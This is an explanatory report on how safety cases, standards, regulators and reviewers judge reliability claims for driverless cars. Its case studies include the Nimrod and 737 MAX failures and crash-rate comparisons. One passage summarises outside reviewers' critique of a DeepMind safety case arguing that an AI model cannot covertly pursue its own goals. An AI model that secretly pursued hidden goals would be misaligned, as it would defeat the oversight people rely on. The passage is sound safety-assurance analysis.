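Suppose a driverless car has to turn left at an American junction with no green arrow, crossing the path of oncoming traffic. Its developers claim that it will collide with an oncoming vehicle no more than once in ten million such turns, on mapped city streets with speed limits of up to 40 miles an hour and no snow. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

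They divide the claim by what could go wrong. The planning software could choose a gap that is too short, the perception software could give the planner a wrong distance or speed, or the turn could take longer than planned because a pedestrian steps into the street the car is entering.

Engineers can use a proof to check the planning software. They assume that perception is accurate to within 2 metres and 1 metre per second, that the turn takes four seconds, and that oncoming drivers accelerate by no more than 2 metres per second squared. A vehicle that appears to be approaching at 18 metres per second (40 miles an hour) could then cover 92 metres during the turn. Adding 2 metres for the error in distance means the car must wait unless the vehicle appears to be at least 94 metres away. Engineers can prove that the code follows this rule at every speed, but they need road data to find out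 how often the assumptions hold.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Collisions this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never starts a turn without enough distance, if its assumptions hold | Formal proof | None |
| Perception exceeds its error limits in at most one turn in a million, and at most one such error in 20 leads to a collision | Three million recorded turns with no such error, and simulation of the consequences | 1 in 20 million turns |
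| Turns that take too long rarely end in a collision | Simulation with importance sampling, checked on a test track | 1 in 20 million turns |

The last column adds up to one collision in ten million turns, as claimed. If the developers are 95% confident in each of the two limits, they can be at least 90% confident in the total.

A good reviewer would challenge the side claim that these three subclaims cover every kind of collision. A truck waiting to turn the other way could hide a motorcycle behind it. This would not be a perception error, because no sensor could detect the motorcycle, and the proof covers only vehicles that are in the planner's data. To remove this defeater, the developers have to change the car. They could program it to assume that any hidden stretch of road may contain a vehicle, and to edge forward until its sensors have a clear view. They would then need to add a fourth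 subclaim, with its own evidence, and lower the limit for at least one of the other three.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole vehicle. It has long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case must deal with, but it sets no driving test or maximum crash rate.

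The standard also requires safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement exceeds its limit in service, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt.

In the left-turn example, the car could compare its estimate at the start of each turn with the oncoming vehicle's position a second or two later, when the vehicle is closer and easier to measure. If the fleet makes a million of these turns a month, the developers should expect no more than about one excessive error a month. If the claim were true, the chance of six in a month would be less than one in 1,000. Those six errors would probably not have caused a collision yet, because only one in 20 does. If the developers counted only collisions, they would probably take about a year to notice the problem. However, the car can't check its estimate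 for a vehicle it never detected, so this indicator doesn't cover those cases.

Researchers are still working out which indicators predict crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two candidates, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The test used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision at current speeds would do so about 83% of the time. These results are useful, but a driverless car could fail to recognize a pedestrian without having followed another vehicle too closely beforehand.

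UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Koopman (2023), an engineer who led the standard's drafting, urged Congress to make companies follow their own industry's safety standards, as the US Department of Transportation had proposed in 2020.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 as a stricter way to build and challenge safety cases. Developers use a small set of standard argument steps, such as dividing a claim or making it more precise, and justify each step with a side claim. Throughout, they look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record those they have answered. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which no remaining or overlooked doubt is serious enough to change the decision.

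Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose the car in the example completes 200 left turns on a test track without a collision. A car that met its claim would almost certainly do this, but a car that collided once in 10,000 turns, a thousand times too often, would also have a 98% chance of doing it. The result therefore provides almost no evidence for the claim.

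The method does not provide a reliable formula for the confidence that a whole case deserves. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as a research topic and expect assessors in many situations to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. Conservative Bayesian inference can help with a subclaim about a failure rate, but it can't estimate the probability that everyone has overlooked a hazard such as the hidden motorcycle.

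### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules that make the safety case central to approval. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that their legal force differs. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as Japan and the European Union, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Countries that apply it are bound by it and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

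Under both, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the ADS. Auditors examine this system. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case that uses evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, and must show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, report safety-related events to the authorities and keep data that investigators can retrieve.

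The rules set few numerical limits on driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but the text gives no number of miles or scenarios that would demonstrate this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a UN session in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

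Assessors can still run their own tests. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let them choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during testing. If the ADS had contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

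The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) quotes the general UN standard that an ADS must be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is harder to measure against than the average driver's crash rate. Waymo's low injury rate does not by itself show that its cars meet the standard, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, without favouring any one method. One manufacturer could compare its car with a model of an attentive driver who brakes after a fixed reaction time, and another could use a list of good driving behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping, which would compare the system with someone who drives well enough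 to start training as a driving examiner. Allowing different methods is reasonable while nobody knows which works best. But two approved cars may then have met quite different standards, and a manufacturer could seek approval from the most lenient authority, knowing that other countries will recognize the approval.

Regulators are already working on gaps in Regulation No. 185. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment rule, and vice versa. Japan has asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing what to do. Developers of such a car could not neatly divide a left turn into perception and planning, as the example does, and might struggle to find the root cause of a collision.

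The British government expects Regulation No. 185 to come into force in early 2027. The underlying treaty gives countries six months to object, so UN News's figure of about a month after adoption is too short for the regulation.

### Approval in the United States, California and Britain

The main difference between the approval systems is how much evidence someone outside the company examines before the cars carry passengers.

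| System | Before release | After release | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An authority audits the manufacturer and reviews its safety case | The manufacturer monitors its cars and reports safety-related events | The authority can withdraw approval, and other countries can ban cars that do not conform |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies that its cars meet existing vehicle standards | Companies report crashes, and NHTSA investigates defects | NHTSA can order a recall |
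| California | The company needs state permits for testing, deployment and passenger service | The company reports to the state regulators | The regulators can suspend or restrict permits |
| Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The vehicle needs type approval and authorisation, and the operator of a driverless service needs a licence | The government monitors the fleet, and independent inspectors investigate incidents | The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw authorisation |

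No US federal standard yet tests how well an ADS drives. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA planned to deal with unreasonable risks in early, small deployments by investigating defects and having companies correct them. This policy was defensible for a few test cars but is less so for a fleet like Waymo's, which drives more than two million miles a week in California alone, because a bad update can now affect thousands of journeys before anyone opens an investigation. A recall requires the manufacturer to remedy a defect but does not necessarily take the cars off the road in the meantime.

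NHTSA is now planning its first rules on ADS performance (RIN 2127-AM99). In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said he wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He also wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply.

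American law favours fixed tests, since federal vehicle standards have to be objective. A fixed test also treats every company alike, whereas a regulator judging safety cases may not. But developers can tune a car to the test. If the test for construction zones always used the same cones at the same spacing, a car could pass it and still drive into a closure with a different layout. NHTSA could reduce this problem by randomly varying the details of the test within published ranges.

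The US vote for the Global Technical Regulation does not by itself change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start a national process for adopting it, but can decline if they give their reason in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA may instead include safety cases in its new voluntary guidance, which is open for comment until July 2027.

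For now, California regulates much of what federal rules don't. The state's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant for deployment must describe the ODD, summarize its testing and certify that it considers the cars safe. In 2025 the DMV proposed asking for a safety case too. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

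Because permits specify where and how the cars may operate, the DMV can restrict one kind of driving without shutting down the whole service, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. It could lose that power under the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 that aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If Congress removes the states' power to stop unsafe cars, it should let NHTSA act just as quickly and selectively.

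Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, type approval will check the vehicle against technical rules, which are likely to include Regulation No. 185. The transport secretary will then decide whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. The Act requires a statement of safety principles to guide that decision, and the government published a draft for consultation in June 2026. The draft's ten principles include adapting to weather, responding to emergency services and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. When a company compares its cars with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

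The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argues that British trials will be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. This is right for a new fleet, as the RAND mileages show, but the argument is weaker once thousands of cars are in service. The law requires the government to assess the whole fleet every year, and a target for injury crashes would make it much harder for the government to avoid a clear conclusion.

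Most of the British system is not yet operating. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, noted in July that the government still had to write the detailed rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. The government has been aiming to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Cases written to persuade

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval, so they look for evidence that the system is safe and stop when they have enough. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Nancy Leveson argued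 in 2011 that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to overlook contrary evidence.

Supporters of safety cases have responded by making challenges to the case part of the method. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a "counter case" to refute a claim, and they invited outside experts to workshops to find defeaters in their own templates. Safety performance indicators also help, because a company can't argue away a breach of a limit it set in advance. The British Act adds a legal deterrent by making it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American campaign group Center for Auto Safety, includes a check on whether competent, independent auditors have passed the case.

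This is a good reply, and approval without a safety case doesn't avoid the problem. Boeing's engineers also had to persuade the FAA that a mistaken MCAS activation was manageable, and a written argument would at least have exposed their assumption about pilots to challenge. But a search for defeaters works only if finding one doesn't put the developers at a disadvantage. A left-turn safety case that omits the hidden motorcycle looks tidier than one that includes the problem and its repair. Regulators should ask for the full list of defeaters, including those found by outsiders, and what the developers changed in response to each. They should be suspicious of a case in which nobody found a serious defeater.

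## The expertise needed to judge a reliability claim

A list of defeaters is useful only to someone who can tell serious doubts from trivial ones and would notice if the most serious were missing. Both abilities require at least six kinds of knowledge, and hardly anyone has all six.

### What an assessor has to know

The assessor first has to know the application and its hazards. Someone who has never worked with fire crews might accept that an automated car in a situation it cannot handle is safe once it stops, although it could be blocking a fire engine.

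An assessor who knows statistics but not software can trust a test record too much. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong output when the counter wraps round to zero. After 65,535 successful runs in a row, the 3/r rule would support 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in about 21,800 runs, but the next run would fail. A programmer reading the code could spot the problem in minutes.

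People with the opposite gap, who don't understand the statistics of rare events, take chance results seriously. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in all 20 cities where it operates, and an analyst tests each city separately at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance that at least one city will show a statistically significant difference is about 64%. The company could advertise that result if it favored the fleet, or critics could use it against the company if it didn't.

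Assessing machine learning requires its own specialist because a precise test result may apply only to the test data. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, or 95.7%. A sample that large keeps the random error below one percentage point, but they add uncertainty by hand because they may not know enough about the quality of the dataset. An assessor who didn't understand this might expect the detector to find 95.7% of the cones at a road closure unlike any in the data.

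An assessor without knowledge of human factors might assume that a tired pilot surprised by a failure would react as quickly as volunteers who knew one was coming.

Finally, the assessor has to know how the field data were collected. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, who used 42 Californian crashes from 2014 to 2016 and concluded that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. But California made companies report any damage, including scrapes that human drivers rarely report.

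Mistakes of this kind can also favour the cars. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, for which researchers had estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. That is 27 times the police-reported rate that IIHS found there, presumably because the estimate includes many minor contacts. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), object that the estimate rested on assumptions that made human drivers look worse than they are.

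### Two reviewers, three safety cases

Even people who know what bad arguments look like miss many of them. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team independently read three real safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. The two then agreed on which of their comments identified actual fallacies.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Different fallacies in total |
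|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first case, only four of the 29 fallacies were on both reviewers' lists, partly because A stopped marking one repeated mistake after the first few instances while B marked every one. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages, and neither found the other's.

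The third case allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. B found four of A's ten fallacies, which suggests that B catches about 40% of them. If B's eight are 40% of the total, there were about 20, of which the two reviewers together found 14 and missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to spot.

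Some of the mistakes were serious. One safety case argued that a pilot training course had a valid design, but three of its four supporting reasons were only that somebody had specified parts of the course. Another argued that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, but left out aircraft passing between regions.

The reviewers were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and the team chose cases that outsiders could follow. The study therefore shows that a careful outsider can find bad reasoning, but it didn't test whether outsiders can find a missing hazard. It had only two reviewers, but regulators should still be wary of relying on a single reader.

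### Can anyone calculate how confident to be?

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate a numerical confidence in the top claim of a safety case. The assessor rates each piece of evidence and how strongly it supports the claims above it, and a formula combines the ratings.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques and found that nine gave implausible answers in some examples. Two of the other three had no worked example from which to build such a test, and the third's example was unsuitable.

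One common problem was that good evidence in one place could hide missing evidence in another. Suppose a safety case covers 21 hazards, with perfect evidence for 20 and none for the last. A technique that takes a simple average gives 95% confidence. If the engineers split each of the 20 into two smaller hazards, the figure rises to 98%, although the system is no safer.

Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical support. Cyra and Górski tested one by asking 31 master's students to rate arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same argument twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set its parameters. Nair and colleagues presented the other technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments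 more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but their opinion is weak evidence because none of them had seen the technique tested.

These methods also take time. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that three of them would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. The 13-hour method is their own. The estimates come from a model that assumes judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average. Five minutes may be enough to check that somebody signed a document, but not to check the assumptions of a proof. If the average were an hour, the 13-hour estimate would rise to about 134 hours.

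Practitioners mostly judge assurance cases without quantitative methods. In interviews, 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases most often mentioned peer review, looking for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and comparing the case with a checklist. They were wary of quantitative methods, partly because of the extra work. Their caution seems justified, because a calculated figure of 95% looks more objective than a reviewer's opinion but depends on dozens of such opinions.

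### When experts are 90% sure

Some methods require a number from an expert. Conservative Bayesian inference, for example, starts with the assessor's confidence that a system meets its target. The result is only as good as the assessor's calibration. An assessor is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence turn out to be true.

Experts often do worse than that. In 2004, Magne Jørgensen and colleagues found that when software professionals gave a range they were about 90% sure would include the actual effort a project took, it did so only 60% to 70% of the time. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor with 90% confidence needed the fleet to drive 69 million miles without a death. If assessors who say 90% are right only 65% of the time, the fleet should drive about 216 million miles without a death.

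Calibration may well be worse for safety than for project estimates, because a project manager learns within months whether an estimate was right, while an engineer who puts a failure rate at one in ten million hours may never find out. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one remedy, which is to test experts on related questions with known answers and give more weight to the judgments of those who do well. For software, these questions could come from records of how often verified components later proved faulty, if companies kept such records.

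### Assessors on the manufacturer's payroll

The people who know a system best usually work for the company that built it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. This gives the agency expertise it could not easily hire, but those employees' pay and promotion depend on the manufacturer.

At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In 2019 an international group of aviation authorities reported that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, had changed during development. The group also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some employees acting for the FAA.

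The US House transportation committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these employees knew about the Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS but had not told the FAA.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses for this work and give them advisers at the agency. Supervisors who interfere with that work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical new design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

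The last of these changes most directly addresses the key mistake, which was an assumption about pilots. The protection against pressure is less complete. An expert panel required by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect these employees' salaries.

### Outside audits and NHTSA's staff

A driverless car company can hire an outside auditor, but audits differ greatly in what they check. For the left turn in the earlier safety case, one auditor might confirm only that the company has a procedure for listing hazards, that engineers followed it and that a manager signed the result. Another might test whether the turn is safe by rerunning the simulations and looking for hazards the company missed, and find the motorcycle hidden behind a truck.

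Companies usually publish a summary of an audit, not the full findings, so outsiders often can't tell what kind of audit it was. The audit that Waymo cites for its remote assistance is useful evidence about how the company organizes that work, but it doesn't establish how often an assistant will misread a video, as one did with the school bus in Austin. A published audit should therefore state which claims the auditor examined, what raw data the auditor saw and what problems the auditor found.

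Audits matter more when the regulator has few specialists. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA was missing its own deadlines for defect investigations. In February 2025 the government dismissed about 4% of NHTSA's staff, including several of the few who specialized in automated driving. Since then the number of automated cars on the road has grown quickly, and NHTSA has begun work on its first rules for how they perform. The agency needs the same few specialists to write a good test for construction zones and to judge a safety case.

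### What outside reviewers need to see

Independent reviewers are of little use without access to the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed a safety case from another field. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its AI models was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. They had little contact with the company.

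The reviewers had only the published case, but they could still test its logic. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the faulty CrowdStrike update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone needing to hide it.

They could not establish some more basic facts, such as what "severe harm" meant, which tools the model could use, which employees would use it and whether the case had influenced any decision. They recommend that developers give reviewers all of this, along with the hazard analysis and an explanation of how long the case will remain valid. They also recommend that reviewers make their own list of the ways harm could happen and compare it with the developer's.

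The same advice applies to reviewing a driverless car. Reviewers are more likely to think of the hidden motorcycle if they start with what can happen on the street than if they start with the company's list of hazards, because with the list they will probably just check that each hazard has been addressed.

### The RAVE checklist

Reviewers of crash statistics have a more specific guide in *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which gives 15 recommendations for comparing automated cars with human drivers, divided into 43 items. It requires 28 of the items wherever they apply and the data allow, and recommends the other 15.

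Some of the advice prevents mistakes that are easy to overlook. Counting crashes after which a vehicle needed towing can bias a comparison against driverless cars, because a light knock can disable their sensors, so they may need a tow when an ordinary car would drive away. Results should also be in crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Improving from 750,000 to 1,000,000 miles per crash cuts crashes by 25%, while improving from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts them by 50%, though both add 250,000 miles. A given reduction in minor crashes doesn't imply an equal reduction in serious ones, because their causes differ.

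Seven of the 15 people who wrote the checklist worked for companies developing automated vehicles, four of them at Waymo. The advice is still sensible. For example, it recommends erring towards underestimating the cars' safety when some bias is likely to remain. Oddly, though, Scanlon and colleagues recommend but do not require adjusting for differences in where and when the vehicles drive, even though these differences can easily change the result.

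The table applies the checklist's main items to the IIHS finding that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. Two of the three IIHS researchers, Teoh and Kidd, also helped write the checklist.

| Checklist item | What the IIHS researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with differences in crash reporting | Judged which crashes people would normally report, and counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo | Met, but by judgment |
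| Match the driving conditions | Used the same urban areas and left out freeways, but could not adjust for time of day | Partly met |
| Use the same units | Counted vehicles in crashes per million miles for both groups | Met |
| State the statistical uncertainty | Gave a 95% interval, from 60% to 75% lower | Met, though the interval leaves out errors of judgment |
| Describe the cars and where they drove | Gave the company, cities and years, but combined all software versions | Mostly met |
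| Keep the conclusion within the data | Limited it to the driverless cars they studied | Met |

The study does well, but a headline such as "Driverless cars are 68% safer than people" would overstate its result. It would extend a finding about one company to all companies, and a finding about reportable crashes to safety in general, including deaths. It would also omit that the result applies only to four urban areas and to roads other than freeways.

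### Questions for non-specialists and specialists

People who have to make a decision about a system, or ride in it, can learn a lot without technical training. NCC Group (2024), a security company, lists statements that decision-makers should be able to make honestly, such as that they have "actively explored doubts" and know what evidence could disprove the claim. Anyone can ask the following questions, and a vague answer to one of them is a good reason to withhold trust:

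- Which system and software version is the claim about, and where and when will people use it?
- What counts as a failure, and how many miles, hours or demands did it take to produce the number of failures reported?
- Who collected the data, who paid the assessor, and what did the assessor not get to see?
- What result would have persuaded the developers that the system was not safe enough?
- What serious problems did reviewers find, and what did the developers change?
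- What has changed since the developers gathered the evidence?

Other questions need a specialist, because a wrong answer can sound just as convincing as a right one:

- Has the hazard analysis left out anything that people who work with such systems would expect?
- Do the assumptions of the proof hold on the real computer, and could the tests have missed a failure?
- Does the statistical method suit such rare events, and what supports any prior belief it uses?
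- Do the data used to test a neural network resemble what it will meet in service?
- Will people who are surprised, busy or bored respond as the developers assume?
- Does the human benchmark cover the same kinds of crash, on the same kinds of road?
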